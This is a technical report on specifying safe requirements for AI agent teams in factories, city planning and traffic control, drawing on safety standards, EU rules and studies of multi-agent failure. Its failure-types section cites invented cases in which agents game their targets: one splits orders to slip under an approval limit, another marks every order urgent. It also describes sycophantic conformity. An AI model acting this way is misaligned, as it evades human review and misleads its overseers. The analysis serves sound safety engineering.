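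If an agent has to notice the person and command the stop, the robot can't begin to brake until the agent has done both. In the fastest set of runs in Köhle and colleagues' simulation, an order took an average of 48 seconds and 21 tool calls, or about 2.3 seconds per call. A person walks 3.7 metres in 2.3 seconds. A protective function has to meet its limit even in the worst case, and the slowest combination of task and team structure averaged 1,050 seconds per order.

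Claims of real-time performance need checking for the same reason. Henkel and colleagues counted 27 systems with some real-time capability, but they accepted the publications' own descriptions. Some publications gave no guaranteed response time, and in others the fast part was a sensor monitor rather than the model. A supplier should state the longest delay the system can produce and what happens if it exceeds that limit.

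A faster model's outputs would still vary, so a quick answer could be wrong. If the same agent moves the robot and watches for people, a single error could also affect both tasks. For example, one misread record could make it report the cell empty and start the arm.

When a schedule arrives 30 seconds late, the factory usually loses 30 seconds of production, so an AI agent can do the planning as long as separate equipment keeps the machinery safe under every command the agent can send. Engineers can test this by deliberately sending wrong commands, such as a request to start the robot while the gate is open. The design fails the test if safety depends on the agent withdrawing the request.

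### From hazard to safety integrity level

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety. Machine builders more often apply IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1, which follow similar principles, but the reasoning is easiest to follow in IEC 61508. As an example, suppose a robot in a manufacturing cell lifts metal castings into a milling machine. An operator walks in through an opening with a light curtain several times an hour to clear metal chips. The figures below are illustrative.

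The hazard is that the arm moves while the operator is within reach. Engineers first try to remove this hazard, perhaps by carrying the chips out of the cell on a belt so that nobody needs to enter. If that is impractical, they need a protective function, in this case stopping the arm when someone breaks the beams.

Next they work out how much risk reduction this function has to provide. Say the company will tolerate at most one serious injury in 10,000 years of operating the cell, which is the same as one a year across 10,000 such cells. The cell runs for 4,000 hours a year. If the function failed, the operator would often see the arm still moving and stay clear, so the engineers estimate that one failure in ten would cause a serious injury before anyone repaired it. The highest tolerable rate of dangerous failure is then:

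0.0001 injuries per year ÷ (4,000 hours per year × 0.1) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is one dangerous failure in four million hours. The engineers compare the figure with the bands in IEC 61508, which has one set for functions needed at most once a year and another for functions needed more often or continuously.

| Safety integrity level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Often or continuously needed: dangerous failures per hour |
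|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The operator enters several times an hour, so the right-hand column applies and the function needs SIL 2. It also has to meet the calculated figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, because a function that only just qualified for SIL 2 would fail up to four times as often as is tolerable for this cell.

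The limit covers the whole chain, from the light curtain's beams to the robot's brakes. If the curtain fails dangerously at a rate of 0.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety controller at 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ and the robot's stopping circuit at 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ and the design passes, with only 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ left. An agent added to this chain would therefore have to cause, on average, no more than one dangerous failure in 20 million hours, or about 2,300 years of continuous operation, and nobody has evidence that a language model fails that rarely.

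Failure rates are also only part of the standard, because they describe random hardware failures, such as a relay whose contacts weld together. Software faults are design mistakes that were there from the start, so IEC 61508 requires stricter development methods for software at higher levels, including more thorough reviews and tests. From SIL 2 upwards, its 2010 edition lists using AI to correct faults and reconfiguring the system while it runs as "not recommended". Both techniques closely match what agents are supposed to offer. A supplier who wanted an exception would have to justify it to the assessor.

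### Standards for robots and for AI in safety functions

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application or cell. The 2011 edition set one general default for the performance of safety functions, which roughly matched the SIL 2 result above. The 2025 edition specifies the performance that individual safety functions need. It also includes the earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people and covers cyberattacks that could affect safety.

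These requirements apply whether a fixed program or an agent commands a movement. A long-standing rule that is especially relevant to agents is that no other source may start a robot while a technician is controlling it locally with the hand-held control unit. The agents therefore need a signal that the robot is unavailable, and the robot's controller has to refuse their commands whether or not they receive it. The same should apply after a protective stop. A person who can see that the cell is empty should reset the stop, and the agents should have no tool for doing so.

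The main document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function, AI that engineers use only while developing one, and AI outside the function, which may affect it indirectly or be separated well enough to have no effect. It also classifies AI technology by whether existing safety standards are enough to assess it, extra methods can fill the gap, or no adequate methods are known. A language model in a safety function would probably fall into the last group. The report offers guidance but no requirements that a supplier could certify against. ISO and IEC have been working on a more formal specification that builds on it, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

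Most factory agents will fall into the category of indirect effects, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a curing oven overheats once in ten years, and the company tolerates a fire at most once in 5,000 years. The temperature cut-out may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which is SIL 2. An agent team then starts running the oven hotter and fuller to save time, and it overheats every two years. The unchanged cut-out now allows a fire about once in 1,000 years. To restore the original risk, the cut-out would have to fail at most once in every 2,500 times it is needed, which is SIL 3.

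The agents made the cut-out inadequate without altering it. The specification should therefore set the operating limits that the safety calculation assumed, such as temperature and load, and require that they be enforced outside the agents. The factory should also count how often each protective function acts, because a rising count means that the calculation no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

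### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets the safety requirements for machinery sold or put into service in the EU. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that manufacturers must follow the Directive until that date and the Regulation from then on, with no option to choose between them. Dealers may keep selling machines that were already on the market under the Directive.

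The manufacturer must determine the machine's limits, identify its hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, and then eliminate or reduce them. The European Union counts several machines as one piece of machinery if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole, and the risk assessment must include the risks from their interaction. Assessing each robot separately is therefore not enough if agents coordinate the line. The assessment must also cover foreseeable changes in the behaviour of machinery that evolves by itself.

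The strictest procedure applies to safety components and built-in systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The manufacturer cannot certify these alone and has to involve an independent organisation, known as a notified body. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a language model that no longer learns after its release. A buyer can avoid this question by keeping the agents out of safety functions.

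The rule on substantial modification may apply to factories that add agents to existing machines. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new guards or other protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. Connecting an agent team that only suggests schedules probably would not qualify, but giving the team control of a robot whose guards were designed for one fixed movement might.

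The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for dispatch systems, also changed the rules for machinery. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation for occupational risk, explains that the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will no longer apply through the AI Act. The European Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amending law, lists the AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

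This leaves about a year and a half in which the new machinery rules apply but their detailed AI requirements may not exist yet. EUROGIP stresses that the general health and safety requirements apply in full during that time, and that manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. A factory that buys an agent team in 2027 can cover this period by copying the requirements it needs, such as logging and incident reporting, into the contract.

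### Government guidance on AI in operational technology

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published their guidance on 3 December 2025 with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary and mainly for operators of critical infrastructure, such as water and power plants, but a furniture factory controls its machines with the same kinds of equipment.

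The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own and that it can invent plausible but false information. They conclude that language models and similar AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. This does not rule out using language models for planning and advice.

For other uses, the CISA guidance recommends limiting active control by AI unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should test new systems first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then in production. Logs should record the AI under its own identity so investigators can tell its commands from those of people and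 other machines.

The agencies also suggest that a factory ask suppliers whether the AI can run on site without a constant internet connection, and that it keep the power to switch AI features off. Suppliers should report any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. In announcing the guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) also advises integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

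The CISA guidance recommends designs in which the factory network sends data out to the AI and the AI has no lasting access back in. This works for an agent that advises a planner, but it conflicts with live control. An agent that operates a conveyor needs a permanent route for its commands, and an attacker who took over the agent could use the same route. A factory that gives agents live control should therefore treat that connection as a separate hazard and allow only a short list of commands through it.

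### Live control or offline programming

Köhle and colleagues describe two ways engineers can use the same agents. In live control, the agents choose each step while the machines run. In offline programming, the agents write a production program in advance. The program runs in a simulation, an engineer reviews and approves it, and the factory then runs it unchanged.

The best argument for live control is that it can deal with unforeseen faults. When a belt falsely confirms a move, a fixed program either continues with incorrect information about the line or stops and waits for a technician. In Köhle and colleagues' simulation, one team structure worked around this fault in all ten runs. Live agents can also respond when a customer changes an order halfway through. Neither task requires them to control safety. If they can choose only among functions that the machines already offer, and separate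 equipment protects people, the worst they are likely to do is waste time and material.

The main argument for offline programming is that people can check a finished program before the machines run it. Engineers can test it repeatedly, compare it with the last approved version and know that the line will run the same steps tomorrow. Slow or unstable answers from the model matter much less because they occur before anything moves. The simulation or the reviewer may catch a bad program, whereas a bad live command may take effect at once. Offline programming also fits the government guidance, since the agents need no permanent connection to the machines.

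Offline programming and live control each have a serious weakness. An offline program is only as good as the simulation that tested it, and Köhle and colleagues acknowledge that physical equipment would add sensor noise and communication delays that their model lacks. Review also takes time, which is a problem for the small batches that made agents attractive. If a factory makes 40 product variants a day and each program takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews take ten hours. Live control avoids this queue by removing the review. Henkel and colleagues also found that most of the systems they reviewed had not been shown to keep working, even in a reduced form, when one of their parts failed.

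The frequency of unforeseen faults should settle much of the disagreement. If a line has one such fault a week, and an engineer needs 20 minutes to simulate and approve a new route, live control would save at most about 17 hours of downtime a year. That is probably too little to justify giving agents constant access to the machines. With five faults a day, the engineer would spend more than an hour and a half daily on reviews, and live control would be much easier to justify.

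Most factories should therefore start with offline programs. When a fault occurs that the program does not cover, the line stops, the agents propose a new program, and an engineer approves it after a simulation. To shorten the approval queue, the engineer can approve a template for a family of products, with fixed limits on speed, position and sequence, so only programs outside those limits need a full review. The factory can later allow live rerouting for particular steps, such as choosing between two belts, once its records show that the agents' proposals for those steps needed no correction.

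Equipment that cannot safely stop at once, such as a glass furnace or a chemical reactor, needs a tested shutdown sequence in its conventional controllers before agents are introduced. The agents may request that sequence, but they should not be able to alter it, delay it or cancel it once it is running.

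## Setting the requirements for urban planning

A city can usually pause planning safely, but it can seldom undo a mistake once construction has started. Good records and the ability to revise plans therefore matter more than speed in the requirements for planning agents.

### Three uses at different stages

AI agents can draft or compare land-use plans, stand in for residents in a simulated consultation, or run city systems such as traffic signals. Discussions of AI in cities often conflate these three uses. The survey *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) separates centralised planning, in which agents work for the government, from participatory planning, in which some agents also play residents.

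Plan drafting and simulated consultation are still at the research stage. The main studies use maps and census figures from real districts, but none reports that a city adopted a plan made by agents. Software that adjusts traffic signals has been in service since the 1970s, although it does not use language models.

*Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 online participants were asked to discuss a street redesign with two AI assistants and then vote on it. The design came from a real project in Lausanne, Switzerland, but the participants played citizens of a fictional city, so the study was not a pilot.

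### Agents as planner and residents

*Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (Zhou and Jin, 2024) introduced the idea of using language models for both roles. Zhou and Jin chose two districts of Beijing, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, each with more than 70,000 residents. They kept the housing and the main green areas and treated 42 other plots in each district as vacant. The agents had to assign each vacant plot one of eight uses, such as a school, a clinic or a park.

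One agent played the planner and drew up a first plan from a map. In each district, another 1,000 agents played residents, with ages, education and family sizes that matched census data. Each resident agent listed the three to five kinds of facility it most needed near home. The resident agents then discussed the plan, one at a time for each of the district's four neighbourhoods. In each of three rounds, 50 agents gave their opinions and the others received a summary, after which the planner agent revised the plan.

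Zhou and Jin scored the plans on four measures. "Service" is the average share of basic services within 500 metres of a resident's home, and "ecology" is the share of residents who live within 300 metres of a park or open space. "Satisfaction" is the share of the facilities on an agent's own list that it can reach within 500 metres. "Inclusion" is the same measure for groups such as elderly people living alone. Eight professional planners did the same task for comparison. In Huilongguan, the agents' plan scored 0.787 for satisfaction and the professionals' plan scored 0.650. Both plans scored 0.756 for service.

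The satisfaction result is weaker than it looks because the agents' wishes both shaped their plan and determined its score, whereas the professionals' method did not involve the simulated residents. No real resident of either district judged the plans. Zhou and Jin acknowledge that they left out land ownership and development costs. They also describe Dahongmen as prone to flooding, yet none of their four scores measures flood risk.

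Later studies added more scores and more simulation. In *Intelli-Planner*, Yong, Wang and Sun (2026) combined a language model with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. They planned parts of Beijing, Chicago and Madrid and rated the plans by the sum of five scores, one of which came from agents playing residents, developers and the government. The plans beat the existing layouts by 27% to 45%. The paper does not report that any real residents or planners judged the plans.

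*LiPUP-MA* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024; since updated with 2026 models) tested each plan on simulated residents. In one district of Beijing and one of Berlin, 300 agents went through a simulated day and commented on their trips, and a planner agent used the comments to revise the plan. After three cycles, the Beijing plan's combined score for services, green space and stated preferences had risen from 0.40 to 0.76, but the agents' satisfaction with their day had risen only from 2.57 to 2.69 out of 5. In Berlin, satisfaction rose from 2.57 to 3.12. Three researchers from the project rated 50 of the simulated residents' days and agreed with the model in 86% of cases. Again, no real residents took part, and each result from the simulated days comes from a single run.

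*CityPlanner* (2026) is much larger, with 5,670 planning tasks based on maps of Chinese cities. More tasks make comparisons between methods more reliable, but they can't show that the score measures good planning.

A higher score may not mean a better layout. In all three of Yong and colleagues' cities, assigning uses to plots at random scored higher than the existing layout. The same happened with the combined score in both of Ni and colleagues' districts. Yong and colleagues suggest that the existing layouts are decades old and may not fit current goals, which is probably part of the explanation. But real layouts also reflect soil, drainage, ownership and budgets, which these scores leave out.

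### Why there is no single correct plan

Even a sensible-looking score contains a judgement about what matters. Yong and colleagues measure equity by comparing how far different residential areas are from the nearest school or hospital. For each type of facility, the score is:

equity = e^(−(longest distance − shortest distance) ÷ 800)

Suppose the closest residential area is 100 metres from a hospital and the farthest is 900 metres away. The difference is 800 metres, so the score is e⁻¹, or 0.37. If every area were two kilometres from a hospital, the difference would be zero and the score would be a perfect 1, although everyone would be worse off. Some people would defend the second layout as fairer, but a council should know that the formula scores it higher.

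Adding scores together involves another judgement, which is how much each score should count. Yong and colleagues weight all five scores equally, and their Beijing plan totals 3.63, compared with 3.30 for a plan from a method that uses only a language model. On average, their plan puts 49% of the essential types of service within 500 metres of a residential area, while the language-model plan puts 84% within that distance. If the city counted the service score twice, the language-model plan would lead by 4.14 to 4.12. More data cannot settle which weighting is right, because that depends on whose needs the city puts first.

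Asking the residents does not always settle it either. Suppose a council has one free plot and three equal groups of residents. The first group ranks a park first, a clinic second and housing third. The second ranks a clinic first, housing second and a park third, and the last ranks housing first, a park second and a clinic third. Whichever the council builds, two-thirds of the residents would have preferred one particular alternative.

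The conflict between efficiency and fairness also appears in transport. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) simulated a referendum in which agents representing different communities in Chicago and Houston voted on 27 combinations of bus fares, sales taxes and driver fees. It compared the results with a conventional travel model, which can rank policies by the total benefit to all travellers or by the benefit to the worst-off traveller. The agents broadly agreed with the model but were more opposed to taxes. Because the study didn't compare either with a real vote, it can't show which was closer to public opinion.

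A specification should require agents to present at least two plans that reflect different priorities, rather than choose one by its total score. Each plan should show separate results for every affected group, including the group that loses most. An elected or otherwise accountable person should choose between the plans and record the reason.

### Can simulated residents replace consultation?

Consulting residents is slow and expensive, and the people who attend public meetings may not represent the neighbourhood. Simulated residents can answer questions about ten possible sites in an afternoon. Language models can also predict the average results of many survey experiments. If the models could predict how different groups would respond as well, city officials might reasonably ask whether they still needed to consult people.

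In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a survey of 843 Americans about affordable housing. Respondents had rated their support, on a scale from 1 to 4, for a development two miles from their home and for one an eighth of a mile away. Support was an average of 0.465 points lower for the nearer development, and the drop was larger among homeowners than renters. The researchers gave the same questions to eight open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), with 720 simulated interviews planned for each.

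Only Qwen 2.5 14B matched the human difference between owners and renters closely enough to meet the researchers' preset standard. However, it did so only on average, with large errors for two of the three political groups. The table shows how much more owners' support fell than renters'.

| Group | Human respondents | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Republicans | 0.335 | 0.044 |
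| Independents | 0.326 | 0.500 |
| Average of the three | 0.285 | 0.242 |

The model understated the difference between owners and renters among Republicans and overstated it among Independents, and the two errors partly cancelled out. A council that relied on the model would have concluded that Republican owners and renters react almost alike and missed a real conflict between them.

The model's answers were also too uniform. In the median subgroup, their variance was only about a tenth of that among real people, so the small minority that feels strongly enough to go to court could disappear from the simulation. Asking about the nearby development first also changed the model's difference between owners and renters by 0.367 points, more than the whole difference among the human respondents.

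This was one survey in one country, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Newer models might do better, but Cai and colleagues argue that they would need to pass the same kind of test. Other research has found similar problems. According to *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026), Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that simulated answers can match broad averages but vary too little and change with the wording of the prompt. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), a study of simulated opinion in Singapore, cites research in which simulated answers were more accurate for "young, male, Chinese, and Christian" personas. If that pattern is common, simulation will work worst for some of the groups that consultations already struggle to reach.

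One response is to calibrate the agents. *CityReal* (2026) adjusts the text that guides its simulated residents until their decisions match statistics on how real people behave. This may work well for daily travel, where a city has plenty of records. It is less convincing for a new proposal that residents haven't seen, because there are no records of their views on it.

A more modest defence is that simulated residents only screen options before the real consultation. Cai and colleagues accept this use, for example to test survey questions or estimate whether a proposal is likely to shift average opinion. Ni and colleagues write that any practical use of their system must include professional planners, public deliberation and validation by the affected communities.

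Screening can still do harm if it removes options. If simulated residents narrow ten sites to three, the public never gets to discuss the other seven. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty that covers many environmental decisions in Europe, requires public participation early, "when all options are open". A city should therefore publish every option the agents considered. Agents may add options or suggest an order for discussing them, but a named planner should justify each option the city drops.

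AI can also help real residents take part and give their own opinions. In the experiment by Hausladen and colleagues, one assistant answered factual questions and the other encouraged participants to consider trade-offs and other people's perspectives. Participants who had first seen the project in a narrated 360-degree video remembered more about it than those who had read a web page, and they more often mentioned who would benefit when they talked to the assistants. *CoDesignAI* (2026) lets a group add an urban designer agent and a planner agent to its discussion.

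### An example: homes that stay dry but cannot be evacuated

A town might want to build 1,200 new homes on raised ground beside a river and split the planning among three AI agents. The housing agent must fit all the homes within walking distance of a station. The flood agent must keep every floor above the level of a flood with a 1-in-100 chance of happening in any year. The transport agent must make sure everyone can leave by car within two hours.

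All three agents meet their targets. Two roads lead out of the estate. River Road can carry 900 cars an hour and Hill Lane can carry 300, for a total of 1,200 cars an hour. With 1.5 cars per home, the estate's 1,200 homes have 1,800 cars that have to leave, which takes 1,800 ÷ 1,200 = 1.5 hours.

But River Road is low and floods about once every 20 years. The emergency services would order an evacuation only if they expected the water to reach the homes, and they would do so about four hours ahead. By then, River Road would already be under water. Evacuating all 1,800 cars by Hill Lane alone, at 300 cars an hour, would take 6 hours, so 600 cars and the people from 400 homes would still be on the estate when the water arrived.

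Planning agents can each calculate correctly and still produce an unsafe joint plan. For example, a transport agent might assume that every road is open, while a flood agent considers only the homes. A coordinator that only checks whether each agent met its target would approve the plan, even if residents could not get out during a flood. To prevent this, the requirements must state that every home needs a way out that stays open during a flood and has enough capacity for everyone to leave in time. People have to write such shared requirements before the agents start, because a later check of the joint plan can only apply rules that someone has written down. All the agents must also use the same flood scenario.

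The town could easily overlook the mistake for years. If River Road has a 5% chance of flooding each year, it has a 77% chance of staying dry for the first five years. Over 60 years, the chance of at least one flood is 95%.

Once the planners know about the problem, they could, for example, build 800 homes first and the other 400 only after the town has raised River Road. Hill Lane can carry 1,200 cars in four hours, which is enough for 800 homes at the assumed 1.5 cars per home. At two cars per home, it is enough for only 600. Simulated residents can't yet supply reliable evacuation figures. *GenWorld* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) models the Japanese city of Higashihiroshima with 196,608 synthetic residents but leaves calibrated evacuation forecasts to future work.

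### Traceable data and reasons that people can challenge

In the flood example, a good record would have exposed the error by showing that the transport agent used a map without flood levels. A plan should therefore give the source and date of every figure and assumption, along with any changes that a person or an agent made to them.

Yong and colleagues inferred the use of some plots from nearby businesses and building types, because OpenStreetMap, the public map they used, did not always record land use. Ni and colleagues relabelled inconsistent entries by hand and merged or removed small fragments of land. These shortcuts are reasonable in an experiment, but in a real plan a removed fragment could be somebody's garden, so the city needs to check the plots against the land registry.

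AI agents are also weak on planning rules. In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng and Zhu (2026) tested 25 language models and found them better at analysis than at recalling facts. They attribute this to how much planning knowledge depends on the institution, the place and the date. Agents should therefore take every legal limit from the current official text and cite the exact clause.

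A buyer can test traceability by picking 50 figures from a finished plan at random and asking the supplier to trace each one to its source. Even if all 50 pass, up to about 6% of the figures in the plan could still be untraceable, so an important plan needs a larger sample.

Objectors and courts also need to know why the agents recommended a plan, but a model's fluent explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached its choice. When Cai and colleagues asked three models to explain themselves before answering, 21% to 35% of the answers changed. These results cast doubt on the suggestion in *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* (2024) that a planner agent could transparently explain all the reasons behind its decisions.

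The city should publish the data, the assumptions, the weight given to each criterion, the rejected options and the calculations. Ordinary software, rather than a language model, should do the calculations, so that an objector can change one assumption, such as the number of cars per home, and see whether the conclusion still holds. The city can then also reproduce the calculations if the supplier withdraws the language model before a court hears the case. In England, objectors usually have only six weeks to challenge a planning decision in court, so the record should be public by the day of the decision.

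### Decisions that a city can reverse

Planners can't remove all uncertainty by checking their data. Yan and colleagues cite research from 2003 in which demand forecasts for about 85% of rail projects and half of road projects were off by more than 20%. A city should therefore divide a large plan into stages and decide in advance what evidence it needs before each one. For the riverside estate, the stages could look like this:

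| Decision | Evidence needed first | What the town can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the draft | All agents used the same flood and road data | Almost everything, at the cost of staff time |
| Adopt the plan | Planners have answered objections and repeated the calculations | The site, through a formal revision |
| Permit 800 homes | Measured capacity of Hill Lane | The number and position of later homes |
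| Permit the other 400 | A survey of the raised River Road, and actual car ownership on the estate | Whether to build them at all |

After construction, the remaining options, such as building another road or buying back homes, are expensive. The agents should have no tool for issuing a permit or signing a contract, since either could commit the town before anyone has looked at the evidence. The town must also be free to refuse the last 400 homes. If it has already promised them to a developer, or needs the income from them to pay for River Road, it has no practical way to reverse the decision, even if it is formally allowed to.

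### Traffic signals and other live systems

City systems that act within seconds need different requirements. Adaptive signal systems such as SCOOT, developed in Britain, and SCATS, developed in Australia, have long used road sensors to adjust traffic-light timing. Surtrac, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers began testing in Pittsburgh in 2012, is a peer-to-peer team. Software at each junction plans its own green lights and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of incoming traffic. Surtrac's agents are scheduling programs, not language models, which researchers have tested as signal controllers mostly in simulators.

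A language model is better suited to a slower job, such as reading crash reports and proposing a new timing plan for an engineer to approve. The controller at each junction should enforce the safety limits itself. Many controllers already have a separate monitor that switches the lights to flashing if conflicting directions get a green light at the same time. The agents must not be able to alter this monitor.

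The same applies to minimum crossing times. US engineers commonly assume that pedestrians walk at about 1.07 metres per second, so crossing a 15-metre road takes 14 seconds. If an agent cut the crossing time to ten seconds to shorten a queue of cars, a pedestrian walking at that speed would still be more than four metres from the far kerb when the time ran out. The controller has to reject such a command no matter how much delay it would save.

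If the agents fail or lose their connection, each junction should return to a stored timing plan. Flashing lights are a poor fallback at a busy junction because drivers have to work out the right of way themselves. Engineers should test the return to stored timings during rush hour, when a mistake would cause the most disruption.

Traffic agents can also meet their own targets by delaying others, for example by moving a queue to the next junction. The city should therefore measure delays across the whole network and on the roads just outside it, and report delays for buses, pedestrians and ambulances separately from those for cars. In the EU, an AI system used as a safety component in managing road traffic counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

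Engineers can undo new signal timings within minutes, unlike land-use plans. A city can alternate the old and new timings week by week at the same junctions and compare the results. It can't do that with a housing estate, so a supplier's good record with traffic signals is little evidence that its agents can plan one.

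## Finding the ways an agent team can fail

Testing the riverside town's three planning agents individually would not have revealed the evacuation problem, because each agent met its own target. Whoever specifies a team therefore needs a list of the ways its agents can fail together, preferably before anyone builds the team, while the design is still easy to change.

### Six types of failure

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report published by Australia's Gradient Institute, describes six types of failure in teams that a single organisation controls and illustrates each with an invented case. The examples below are also invented, and the text says which ones come from the report.

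In a cascading failure, one agent makes an error and the agents after it build on the result. Reid and colleagues imagine a factory where a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000, the planning agent moves workers from other products, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses. These three agents calculate correctly from the number they receive. A human buyer would probably query a tenfold jump, but a language model typically accepts another agent's output as fact. The first error is hard to predict, because a model that analyses market trends well may still misread a simple chart.

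Agents can also misunderstand a true message. In Reid and colleagues' example of a city power cut, a grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but can't yet carry a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. Thousands of appliances come on at once, and the substation fails again. Ordinary language often leaves out details like these, and models often fill them in without asking. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on the limits of AI agents, cites tests in which models tended to make up plausible values for missing inputs.

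Agents that run on the same or similar models can have a common-cause failure, which Reid and colleagues call "monoculture collapse." Suppose one agent writes a drilling program from a supplier's drawing and two others check it. The drawing gives the radius of a hole, but the model all three run on reads it as the diameter. Both checkers approve a hole half the right width, even though the agents never discussed it. Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem, because many models were trained on overlapping data.

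Conformity, by contrast, develops as agents exchange views. Suppose five agents are comparing sites for new housing, and one states confidently that the local school has 200 free places. None of the agents has checked the figure, but the second repeats it, the third cites both, and the others drop their doubts. The team then treats this agreement as evidence in its final plan. Language models tend to agree too readily, which researchers call sycophancy, and the pressure to agree grows with each agent that does. Voting doesn't help much if the agents can see one another's votes.

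An agent may have correct information but fail to account for what the other agents know or will do. Reid and colleagues call this a deficient theory of mind. After a train crash, for example, two agents might direct ambulances from opposite sides of the line. Both correctly see that the nearest hospital has five free beds, and each sends four patients there, so the hospital receives three more patients than it has beds for.

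Mixed motives arise when the agents' targets conflict. A factory might score its production agent on parts finished per shift and its maintenance agent on breakdowns avoided. The maintenance agent reserves a press for inspection, so the production agent marks every order as urgent to keep the press running. The maintenance agent then starts reserving the press for longer. In a retail example from Reid and colleagues, purchases over $10,000 need approval, so an agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999, and they go through without review.

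One incident can involve several of these types, so each failure doesn't have to fit exactly one. The six types are also incomplete, since Reid and colleagues leave out agents that belong to different organisations and concentrate more on unreliable agents than deceptive ones. When several emergency services bring their own agents, the list also needs to include conflicts over shared vehicles.

### Evidence from failed runs

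The main evidence on how real teams fail comes from Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They closely read 150 traces, which are records of what the agents in a team wrote and did during a run, and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into three categories.

To check that the definitions were clear, three people independently labelled 15 traces. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two people would agree on half the labels by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agree on 94%. The researchers also set up a language model to label traces automatically. Their full collection has more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks for building agent teams.

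Albayaydh and colleagues report one breakdown of the failures:

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | About 42% | Unclear roles, no rule for when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | About 37% | Lost information, conflicting assumptions |
| Checking and finishing | About 21% | Accepting a wrong result, stopping too early |

The largest category consists mostly of decisions people make before a run begins, so it makes sense to look for failures early. Rewording the agents' instructions was not enough to fix the problems, and the teams often needed structural changes. The percentages are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often a team fails. The tasks were mainly programming, mathematics and general office work, and a control room might produce a different mix of failures.

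Models have improved since then, but no published study appears to have repeated the full analysis with teams built on the leading models of 2026. Albayaydh and colleagues found clear progress in choosing a single tool, completing short web tasks and doing narrowly defined programming. They found less progress in making plans that must meet several conditions at once, completing long tasks and coordinating between agents. The finding on coordination is tentative, because only two of their 27 papers focused on it and many of the tests used older models.

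Smaller studies from 2026 show some of the same failures in newer systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' categories to agents that investigate. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agents repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Repetition is therefore still common, but it is a poor warning sign of failure.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes individual cases in which teams had to estimate a probability. In one, the agents criticised one another's answers until the minority view disappeared, an example of conformity. In another, the agents worked in sequence and reached a confident estimate because the later agents had not checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These cases show that the failures still occur, but they don't show how often.

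*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies misunderstandings in teams that discuss a problem over several rounds. The study covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how many successful teams had the same misunderstandings and recovered. Its classification still needs testing on teams in live use.

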